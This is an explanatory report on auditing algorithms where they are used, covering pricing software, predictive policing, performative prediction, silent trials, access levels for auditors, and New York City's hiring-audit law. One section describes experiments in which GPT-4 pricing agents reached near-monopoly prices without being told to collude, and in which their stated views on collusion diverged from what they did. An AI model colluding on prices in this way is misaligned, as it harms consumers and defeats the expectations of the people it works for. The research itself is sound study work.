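The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, and this remains a weakness because a station may change its behaviour for other reasons. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software. That matters because a shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. Allegations of such coordination had led to more than 20 American lawsuits against the rental-software company RealPage by 2023.

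An assessor can't detect the effect by testing such software at only one station. A manager who installs it while the rival still sets prices by hand may correctly report that margins have not changed. If the rival then installs it too, drivers may pay more, although the first station's software is the same as before.

### Language models that set prices

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice in a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor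 was also a machine.

Prices ended up above the competitive level, and how far above depended on the wording of the instructions. One version included an instruction not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Copies of the model given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. As in the hiring experiments with anti-bias instructions, an employee could change the outcome by editing a sentence that looks harmless.

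Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' notes affected their prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading. But price wars came up in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original notes, so concern about them is unlikely to fully explain the high prices, and Fish and colleagues call it a contributing factor.

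The latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports similar results with GPT-5.2, which is much more capable than GPT-4 but no longer OpenAI's newest model. It also cites an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded by communicating with each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes another simulation, in which models decided how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

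ChatGPT's answers to questions about collusion in 2024 were a poor guide to what two such models do when each is simply asked to make money. Fish and colleagues reproduce one answer that would have reassured a merchant, since it described collusion as illegal and unethical. That answer may have been accurate about requests to form a cartel.

### Would simulated collusion happen in real markets?

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. The simulated markets have few sellers, nobody enters or leaves, and everyone sees every price. In the main experiments, costs and demand are stable. Q-learning is slow, and a competitor may be able to exploit an algorithm while it learns. Better forecasting software could even make some markets more competitive, because a seller that accurately predicts a busy period may have more reason to undercut its rivals then. Fish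 and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one time horizon.

The objection about learning time is weaker for language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods. Fish and colleagues also got similar results when they added random noise, made demand uneven or gave the sellers different algorithms. The other objections remain, particularly that high margins would attract new entrants.

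The German evidence is the best answer to the doubts because it comes from real customers and prices. But petrol is close to an ideal case for collusion because the product is nearly identical everywhere, the competitors are few and nearby, and German law makes every price visible at once. Together, the simulations and the German study are convincing evidence that pricing software can raise prices without anyone agreeing to it. They don't show how often this happens in markets such as online retail, where a seller may face hundreds of rivals.

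Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and look for strategies that punish price cuts. Such a test would have to include the software that rivals are likely to run, and the regulator may not know what that software is.

### Feedback in predictive policing

A system's outputs can also change the data it receives, and so change what it does later. Police forces have used software that predicts where crime will occur from records of earlier crime. Those records partly reflect where officers were looking. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac found in 2016 that one such model, PredPol, would direct officers to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. Arrests made there would then become new training data, and the model would send still more officers.

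Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more records, where it records 10 more incidents, so a forecast that A will have more recorded crime is right every day. After ten days, A has 160 records and B still has 40, so A's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent.

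Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records would be less extreme, but it would not correct the error. If ten patrols a day each found one incident, officers would find six incidents in A and four in B, and the split would stay at 60 to 40 however long they collected data.

Incidents reported by the public make the records more accurate because they don't depend on where patrols go. If residents of each district report five incidents a day and the single patrol still adds ten in A, A's share of the records approaches 75 per cent instead of 100, which is still far from the correct 50. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves a more general version of this result in a mathematical model. Police can return to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and public reports weaken the loop without removing it.

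Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the data fed into the software can prevent the loop without changing the software. In the example with ten patrols, dividing the incidents found by the number of patrols gives one per patrol in both districts, which correctly suggests that crime is equal. This correction can't be calculated for B if no officer ever goes there, just as Amsterdam could not learn about errors by welfare applicants whom nobody had investigated. The EU's AI Act requires providers to address such loops in high-risk systems that keep learning while in use.

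### When the model changes what it predicts

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Economists discussed the problem in the 1950s. Perdomo and colleagues gave it a general form for machine learning in 2020, and the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats their work as the start of the field.

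Let *θ* (theta) stand for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, *D*. Here the distribution is *D*(*θ*), the data that people and institutions produce once model *θ* is in use. Developers who retrain on the latest data choose the next model by

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that gives the smallest average loss on data from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

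where *loss* is a measure of how wrong each prediction is, and *t* counts the rounds of retraining. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, which roughly means that the world reacts weakly enough to each new model. The *sensitivity*, *ε* (epsilon), limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, measured as the average distance that data points would have to travel. The minimum curvature of the loss is *γ* (gamma), and a high value means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. The last symbol, *β* (beta), is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit.

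Suppose a model is a single number, *θ*, its forecast of how many incidents police will record in a district each week. Without extra patrols, police record an average of 10. Each forecast incident leads to enough extra patrolling to uncover half an incident more, so the average number recorded is 10 + 0.5*θ*. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*y* − *θ*)², where *y* is the number recorded, then *γ* and *β* are both 1. The sensitivity *ε* is 0.5, so the condition holds.

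The best forecast for any set of records is their average. Starting from zero, retraining therefore gives 10, then 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. The distance from 20 halves each time. An auditor at each step would have seen the following:

| Forecast in use | Average in the data used to train it | Error in a test on that data | Average recorded in use | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
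| 0 | – | – | 10 | 10 too low |
| 10 | 10 | None | 15 | 5 too low |
| 15 | 15 | None | 17.5 | 2.5 too low |
| 17.5 | 17.5 | None | 18.75 | 1.25 too low |
| 20 (stable) | 20 | None | 20 | None |

An auditor who used only stored data would approve every retrained model. An auditor who checked the forecasts against new records would find an error at first, but it would shrink with each round, which would look like steady improvement. At 20, the forecast passes both tests, even though half of the recorded incidents were found only because officers were sent in response to the forecast.

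This may be good or bad, because the extra incidents could be burglaries that the police would otherwise have missed or minor offences that they ignore in other districts. The forecast can be equally accurate in both cases. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in principle, no matter how predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

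Retraining may never settle. If each forecast incident uncovered 1.2 more, the forecasts would rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing until the police ran out of officers. The single patrol that always goes to the district with more records also breaks the condition, because a difference of one record can move the whole patrol. In practice, developers do not know *ε* in advance. To estimate it, a police force would have to vary its patrols for reasons unrelated to the forecast, perhaps by choosing some districts at random to receive no extra officers. An auditor could then compare the 20 incidents recorded under the forecast with the 10 recorded without it.

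## How is a system audited in the place where it is used?

Auditors can rarely persuade a police force to vary its patrols for an audit, so they have developed other methods. With each one, they observe some parts of the setting and hold others fixed or leave them out.

### From fake applicants to fake accounts

Algorithm audits grew out of tests of landlords and employers. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily or Lakisha and count the replies. They assign the names at random, so a large difference in replies probably comes from the name. Other researchers send people to apply in person, which can reveal face-to-face discrimination, but two people always differ in more than their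 race.

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests for internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which often listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 American regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose how they ranked flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Expert programmers who read the published ranking code of the discussion site Reddit disagreed in public about what it did, and some investigators fed data into it to find out. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that harmful discrimination may come from the combination of an algorithm and its data.

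Algorithm audits also have a different target, usually a single company that may well try to stop them. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much.

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs, and a British research institute later expanded the list to six. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) covers reading the code, surveying users, collecting web pages automatically ("scraping"), requesting data through a platform's programming interface, running automated test accounts ("sock puppets") and recruiting real users to collect data. These methods suit someone investigating a social media platform. An auditor who has the help of a hospital or an employer can do more:

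| Method | What it captures of the setting | What it holds fixed or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The designers' rules and goals | Real inputs, staff, users and competitors |
| Paired tests with altered inputs | The response to one changed fact, under the instructions tested | Everything else, usually including what staff do with the output |
| Automated test accounts | A live platform with its current content and advertisers | User behaviour, which the auditor scripts |
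| Data donated by users | What real people see in daily use | People who don't take part |
| Analysis of a deployer's records | Real applicants and staff decisions over time | People and steps that nobody recorded |
| Silent trial | Live inputs, equipment and timing | The response of staff to the output |
| Randomised introduction | The response of staff and its effect on people | Other sites, and changes after the trial |
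| Continuous monitoring | Changes in the population, the staff and the system | Nothing, so it is hard to separate causes |

### Testing from outside

Code review works best on a narrow question. In an Australian consumer case against the hotel-booking site Trivago, computer scientists read the ranking algorithm and explained to the court which features counted most. Another team reviewed forensic DNA-matching software and found an undisclosed function that discarded data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match. Testers who didn't know about that function might never have triggered it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that engineers at large companies rarely understand all of their platform's code, and that harmful behaviour usually emerges in use rather than from a particular line of code.

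Paired tests are better at finding causes because only one fact changes between the two cases. Their weakness is that the result can depend on the rest of the prompt. In the hiring experiments with language models, which used this method, the gap between paired candidates depended on what else was in the prompt.

An auditor can run a similar comparison on a live platform using automated test accounts. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first such studies, from 2015, which found that Google showed more ads for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as male. The accounts behaved identically, so differences in browsing could not explain the result. However, real men and women do browse differently, and platforms use that behaviour to choose ads.

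Recruiting real users avoids this problem. Sandvig and colleagues preferred it partly because they feared that automated accounts could break American computer-crime law, while paying people to click on the same things probably would not. Recruiting users costs more, however, and those who agree to install monitoring software may not be typical. By 2021 auditors had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers, so it could miss what people see on their phones. A survey is cheaper, but people misremember what they have seen and may be reluctant to discuss topics such as income.

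### Running a system on live cases

In a *silent trial*, a model processes live cases but the staff handling them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a held-back part of the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90. On 523 kidneys scanned between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

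The team first suspected that the model did poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was obstructed. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised its AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, its AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The team could not have found this problem by testing on more of the stored images, because those were all JPEGs.

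Keeping the output hidden also prevents the scores from influencing the outcome they are tested against. The study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the scores, a high score might have led them to operate, and the operation would then have made the score look correct. But because surgeons don't see the scores, a silent trial can't show whether they would make better decisions with the model. The retrained model still flagged 46 per cent of the kidneys that did not need surgery, and it is unclear how surgeons would have responded.

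The test Amsterdam ran before its live pilot resembled a silent trial, but the experts checked applications that the model had flagged, which may have influenced their verdicts.

The most direct way to find out how staff respond to a system is to give it to some of them and not to others. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, did this at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A language model checked clinicians' notes during each visit and produced a green, yellow or red signal. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw the signals, while the tool ran in the background for the rest. Independent doctors rated the records without knowing who the patients were. Clinicians who saw the signals made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

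Other findings from the Nairobi trial would not have appeared in a test of the model alone. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians in the group that saw the signals also learned to avoid red ones, and the share of their visits that started with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 per cent. When Penda tried running the check only as a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the advice often came too late because the clinician had already told the patient what would happen next.

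The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters judged written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

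### How much access does an auditor need?

How much an auditor can find also depends on the access that the provider and deployer allow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With *black-box* access, auditors can only send inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access lets them examine and modify the model's internal numbers, and *grey-box* access gives them part of that information. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, documents, internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system.

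Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so rare failures are easy to miss. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also don't reveal which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and a customer who runs the model without that filter needs to know which.

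They illustrate the value of internal access with a chatbot that may adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor limited to queries can collect any number of conversations in which this doesn't happen, but it may still happen in the next one. An auditor with internal access can check whether the user's politics can be worked out from the model's activations. If they can't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to them.

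*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit and emphasises its advantages. Auditors can use the same method on any kind of model, they test the actual system rather than a description of it, and the provider reveals fewer secrets. But the paper's claim that such tests are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice is too strong. In the hiring experiments, large gaps appeared only when the prompts resembled an employer's, so an auditor needs outside-the-box access to see the employer's instructions before writing the queries.

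Providers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the model, secure rooms at the provider's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. In one remote option, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs the tests on the real ones. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors.

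An auditor studying how a setting affects a system can often learn more from documents, records and staff than from the model's internals. Even with a complete copy of a risk model, for example, an auditor could not tell how often caseworkers override it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators inspecting a company examine its policies, processes and outcomes, and interview its staff.

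### Running outside auditors' tests on Amsterdam's data

In Amsterdam, the city supplied what it legally could about Smart Check, including the code and documentation, as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material. But the journalists could not check the city's claims about fairness without data on real applicants. Those individual records had to stay with the city, so the journalists designed tests and city staff ran them.

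The city returned counts of correct flags, wrong flags, correct passes and missed cases, broken down by eight characteristics: gender, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood, and whether applicants were under 30, 40 or 50. The counts covered the training and test data, the test before the pilot and the pilot itself, for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could use them to calculate several measures of fairness, including ones the city had not chosen, and to show that reweighting had made one measure more equal and another less so.

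The arrangement required trust, because the city could have returned wrong or even invented figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not written for publication. But when the city repeated some of the calculations, it got slightly different results, and rounding could not explain all the differences.

Auditors who receive only totals can check whether the wrong flags for men and women add up to the same number as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The two sums must match if no data are missing, because they describe the same people. This check would catch careless errors, but an official could invent figures that add up. Someone with access to the individual records, such as a data protection authority, could also rerun a few tests chosen at random.

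Totals also limit the questions an auditor can answer. If the city breaks down the counts by gender and separately by citizenship, the auditor can't tell how the model treated women without Dutch citizenship. The auditor would have to ask the city for another breakdown, and totals that cover very few people may reveal something about individuals. The journalists spent eight months testing Smart Check and found working with the city time-consuming, but they think the arrangement could become a template for auditing public-sector algorithms. They published their code and the totals so that others can check the calculations.

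### Following jobseekers through Barcelona Activa

An *end-to-end audit* follows people through every stage of a decision process, human and automated. *Applied and Filtered* examines how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matched jobseekers with employers using TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What the agency did not record or could not see |
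|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3 | The analyst turns it into filters and keywords | The keywords |
| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | Which filters the analyst used, and how the platform matches and ranks people |
| 5 | TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Who was left out |
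| 6 | The analyst chooses a shortlist | The reasons for each choice |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic information on the outcome |

The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who compared only these two percentages would have found nothing wrong.

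The shortlists were less equal. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, but women were at no disadvantage for part-time and low-paid jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. The agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than it did men in 15 of 20 sectors.

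The near-equal totals contrast a little less with the ratios than they seem to, because the totals are for hiring and the ratios are for shortlisting. Overall shortlisting rates also differed between men and women, most of all in 2017, so comparing them would have revealed a problem without a breakdown by salary. The hiring figures are also the least reliable part of the data, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers.

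Nobody outside TalentClue's vendor could inspect how the platform matched and ranked people, and neither the agency nor the audit team received its matching rules or the results of any fairness tests. The platform's search filters included sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether analysts used them. The audit team therefore could not determine how much of the gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. Paired tests might have helped, if the vendor had allowed auditors to put matched profiles of men and women on the platform and run the same searches on them.

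Other gaps in the data make it hard to tell whether the disparities were unfair. The records don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so differences in experience could explain part of any disparity. The audit also reports that 24 per cent of records have no gender. This seems inconsistent with its count of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave very few of the 497,000 without one. Men's shortlisting rate in each of the three salary bands is below their overall rate of 11.89 per cent, so the bands probably omit many vacancies.

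The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates account for only 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlist. Since one person can appear in many entries, these may represent far fewer people. The audit's tests of statistical significance seem to treat entries as independent, so this repetition probably makes its results look more certain than they are.

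The audit's sole author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, works for Eticas, the auditing firm whose method it uses. The European Union funded the research project that included the audit, and the funding terms limited the audit to bias. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators. Auditing firms could sell that service, which is a reason to read the recommendation critically, but the evidence for it is reasonable. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to change the system.

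Part of that fall occurred because overall shortlisting rates halved over the period, from about 18 to about 9 per cent, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. If the agency had equal numbers of men and women, the ratio between their shortlisting rates would have risen from about 0.69 to about 0.87, a real improvement but a smaller one than the gap in points suggests. An auditor who visited only in 2017 would have described a quite different system from one who visited only in 2022. Continuous monitoring would have shown the trend as it happened, though someone would still have had to investigate its cause.

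### Choosing tests by watching users

An auditor also has to decide what to test, and a poor choice can make an audit irrelevant. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, cite a study which found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending. They think this made audits of the tool meaningless. In another case they cite, audits of a child-welfare tool overstated racial bias because caseworkers reduced some of the bias by following the tool selectively.

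Harvey and colleagues propose a *contextual audit*, in which auditors observe the people who use a system before deciding what to measure. They tried it on motion-capture software at New York University. Cameras track markers on a person's body, and the software estimates the position of the skeleton. Animators and game designers use the results to make figures move realistically. The researchers trained for a day with the staff who run the system, then experimented for two weeks and interviewed the staff informally.

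The researchers learned that the staff calibrated the cameras carefully but judged the measurements by whether they "look right". The staff assumed that correctly placed markers would give valid results for any human body. But the researchers knew from earlier work that developers had built such systems largely on data from a small number of thin men, so they tested whether the results varied with body size, sex and the date of measurement.

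Harvey and colleagues next compared the software's measurements with tape measurements. They treated both methods as equally open to question, an approach they call *symmetry*, because nobody can see the bones inside a living person's arm and experts disagree about where to measure from. They measured 24 people, 12 of them twice, and the two methods mostly differed by consistent amounts. However, the estimates of shoulder width differed more for people with narrower shoulders, and the estimates of height differed more for taller people. Either the software or the tape measurements could be the cause.

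These results are useful mainly for choosing what to test next, and Harvey and colleagues call them exploratory. The audit found no difference by sex, but it included only 11 men and 13 women, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers also note that they were not expert users and probably placed the markers less accurately than the staff would have, so the results partly reflect their own skill at placing markers.

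### Auditing users and algorithm together

Lam and colleagues experiment on a system's users as well as its algorithm, which they call a *sociotechnical audit*. They paid 244 people to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw for a week. In the second week, the extension paired participants at random and showed each of them the ads meant for their partner. The study did not need the advertising companies' cooperation, because the extension swapped the ads inside the browser. It collected more than 500,000 ads in total.

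People responded better to their own ads than to their partner's on every measure, including interest, clicks and recognition. But after a week of seeing their partner's ads, they responded better to those ads than they had before the swap. Lam and colleagues infer that much of the advantage of targeted ads may come from repeated exposure rather than from a better match with the person. Auditors who recorded only which ads the algorithm delivered could not have found this effect.

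A browser extension can't show what would happen if a law banned targeting for everyone. In the experiment, the swapped ads were still targeted, but at someone else, and advertisers kept bidding as usual. Under a ban, advertisers would presumably change their bids and their ads.

### Realism, repeatability and cost

Audits that include more of the setting are usually harder to repeat. Anyone with the same model, prompts and résumés can rerun a paired test in an afternoon and should get nearly the same result, but an audit that depends on Barcelona's labour market of 2017 can't be repeated under the same conditions. Results can also go out of date quickly, because a platform can change its algorithm the day after an audit ends. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audits advertising to minors on TikTok, lists both low reproducibility and results that soon go out of date among the weaknesses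 of current audits.

Realistic audits also take more time and money. Harvey and colleagues paid participants only $15 a session, but several researchers spent two weeks collecting 36 sets of measurements. Imana and colleagues describe the substantial cost of auditing ad platforms as an ordinary advertiser and discuss a cooperative alternative, in which the platform gives auditors special access under rules that protect their independence. In medicine, randomised trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to help decide which models to test in them. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology departments, says these are not easy to run either. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

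If careful organisations are more willing to open their records, published audits will make the average system look better than it is. Amsterdam and Barcelona Activa both helped their auditors. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Black-box tests depend less on the target's consent, which is a good reason to keep using them despite their limits.

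It therefore makes sense to combine the methods, starting with those that take less work. Kwong and colleagues' hospital first develops a model, then runs a silent trial, and only then lets the model influence care. A deployer could add paired tests before the silent trial, introduce the system to a random half of its staff, and monitor the results by group afterwards. It would also need to keep records that an auditor can use, including the model version, threshold, instructions and overrides. Barcelona Activa could easily have saved its analysts' search terms, so that the auditor could check whether some analysts' searches left out more women than others.

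## What do audits required by law show, and what do they miss?

Amsterdam and Barcelona Activa chose to open their records. An organisation that expects embarrassing results has less reason to do that, and some legislators have responded by making audits compulsory. They then have to decide which systems need an audit, what the auditor must measure and who hires the auditor.

### New York City's Local Law 144

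In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions there. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

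*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculations. The auditor works out each group's selection rate if the tool picks candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample if the tool scores them. From these rates the auditor calculates disparate impact ratios ("impact ratios" in the rules) for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

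An employer that interviews only the top 10 per cent of candidates may learn little from a comparison at the median. Half of the men and half of the women could score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, while men took most of the places in the top tenth. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

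Employers decide whether the law covers their tool. The law applies if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including those of their staff. Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar candidates, and only one may need an audit. This makes some sense, since a score that recruiters ignore does little harm. But it also gives employers an easy way to avoid an audit, because outsiders can't check how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

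### What employers published

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of these employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting a report. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. When a report is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

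Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A low ratio could help someone who sues the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year.

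Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. One low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent, and the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. Auditors may use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on such data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to an applicant's sex or race, so with enough of them the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

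In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a hypothetical tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the most favoured group. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are very unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

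### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but a rejected candidate can rarely know whether the law covered the tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department promised to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their consulting firm conducts the audits that the law requires and would presumably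 gain work from stricter enforcement.

The law remains in force. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, but the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

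### Pooled data

An auditor may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer that relies on the pooled results has to contribute its own data, according to Wright and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues point out that its share may still be very small, or even zero if the employer is new to the tool and has no records yet.

Pooling can hide discrimination completely. Suppose two employers use the same tool, perhaps with different thresholds or for different jobs:

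| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1 |

Both employers could publish the same audit with a ratio of exactly 1. That audit would reassure a woman applying to employer A, even though men there are much more likely to get through than women.

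In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used their results to recommend some of them. With all positions pooled, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

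The researchers then looked at each position separately. They counted a position as harmful to a group only if the ratio was below 0.8 and chance was an unlikely explanation, after correcting for the number of positions tested. They found that 10.6 per cent of positions disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.3 per cent disadvantaged Asian applicants. The positions that disadvantaged Black applicants received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives the hypothetical example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The averages would look balanced, and Bana said this was "roughly the pattern we found".

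Only about 40 per cent of the applicants had stated their race, and the study left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants, so it probably missed some affected positions. A low ratio alone doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. But American guidelines already call for judging hiring one job at a time, and the city's guidance on Local Law 144 doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for single positions.

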